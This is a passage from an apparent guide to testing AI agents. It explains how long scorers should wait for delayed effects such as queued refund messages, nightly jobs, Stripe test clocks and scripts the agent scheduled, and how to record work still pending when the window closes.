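A sensible start is to plant effects and measure how long each takes to appear. The longest measured delay is a better guide to how long to watch for effects than the average, since half the effects or more may take longer than average. If testers have measured 99 delays under similar conditions, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the next one will be longer than all of them. The tests need to run for longer than the delays testers expect, because a test that stops after a day will miss an effect that takes two days to appear.

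Scheduled jobs need separate treatment because their delay depends mainly on the time of day. If a nightly job runs at 23:00, a refund made at 14:00 waits nine hours and one made at 22:55 waits five minutes. The window should extend past the end of every relevant job's next run.

This soon becomes impractical for testers who want to run hundreds of tests a day. They can shorten the wait in several ways.

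Testers can empty the queues by running the workers until no messages remain. They have to count waiting messages, messages that a worker is still handling, messages with a set delay and messages in dead-letter queues. One worker's output may be another's input, so they should repeat the check until they find no new work in a full pass.

Testers can run the nightly job early, as soon as the agent finishes. The payment request then happens hours sooner, but under different conditions. By 23:00, an employee might have noticed the refund and cancelled it, or another run might have changed the card. The job may also select orders by date and ignore any from the same day.

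**Advancing a test clock.** If all programs take the time from a simulated clock, testers can move it to 23:00 and let the scheduled job start normally. A program that still uses the computer's own clock will stay behind, so testers should check which clock each program uses.

Some outside services let testers simulate the passage of time. Stripe's engineering post *Test clocks* describes a clock that does this for subscriptions and other billing objects belonging to customers attached to it. If an agent sets up a monthly subscription at the wrong price, testers can advance the clock and see the next invoice without waiting a month. The clock may not speed up an ordinary refund.

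Stripe's API reference, *Test Clocks*, lists one event for when the clock becomes ready and another for when it fails to advance. The scorer should wait for the first and discard the test if it gets the second. Stripe's *Test your Billing integration* warns that simulations in the web Dashboard may be unavailable for customers with more than three subscriptions or more than 25 related objects, so it is safest to create a new customer for each test.

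Some effects will remain out of reach. A bank can return a refund up to 30 days later, for example. When the window closes, the testers should therefore list the work that is still pending:

| Pending at Monday 14:15 | Next expected event |
|---|---|
| Message for order 4127 on the refund queue | Worker approves the order, usually within an hour |
| Nightly payment job | Runs at 23:00 |
| Script that the agent scheduled in step 4 | Runs at 02:00 |
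| Note that the agent saved in memory | Next run that loads it |

With this list, the test from the start of the example would no longer pass at 14:15. Its result would be "no refund so far, one refund message pending", and the scorer could wait for that message or mark the run as unfinished. If the testers follow the pending work, they should save the agent's trace first, because the trace store may delete it before the last effect arrives. If they cancel the work to clean up for the next test, they should record the cancellation, since the absence of the cancelled effects is not evidence of what the agent did.
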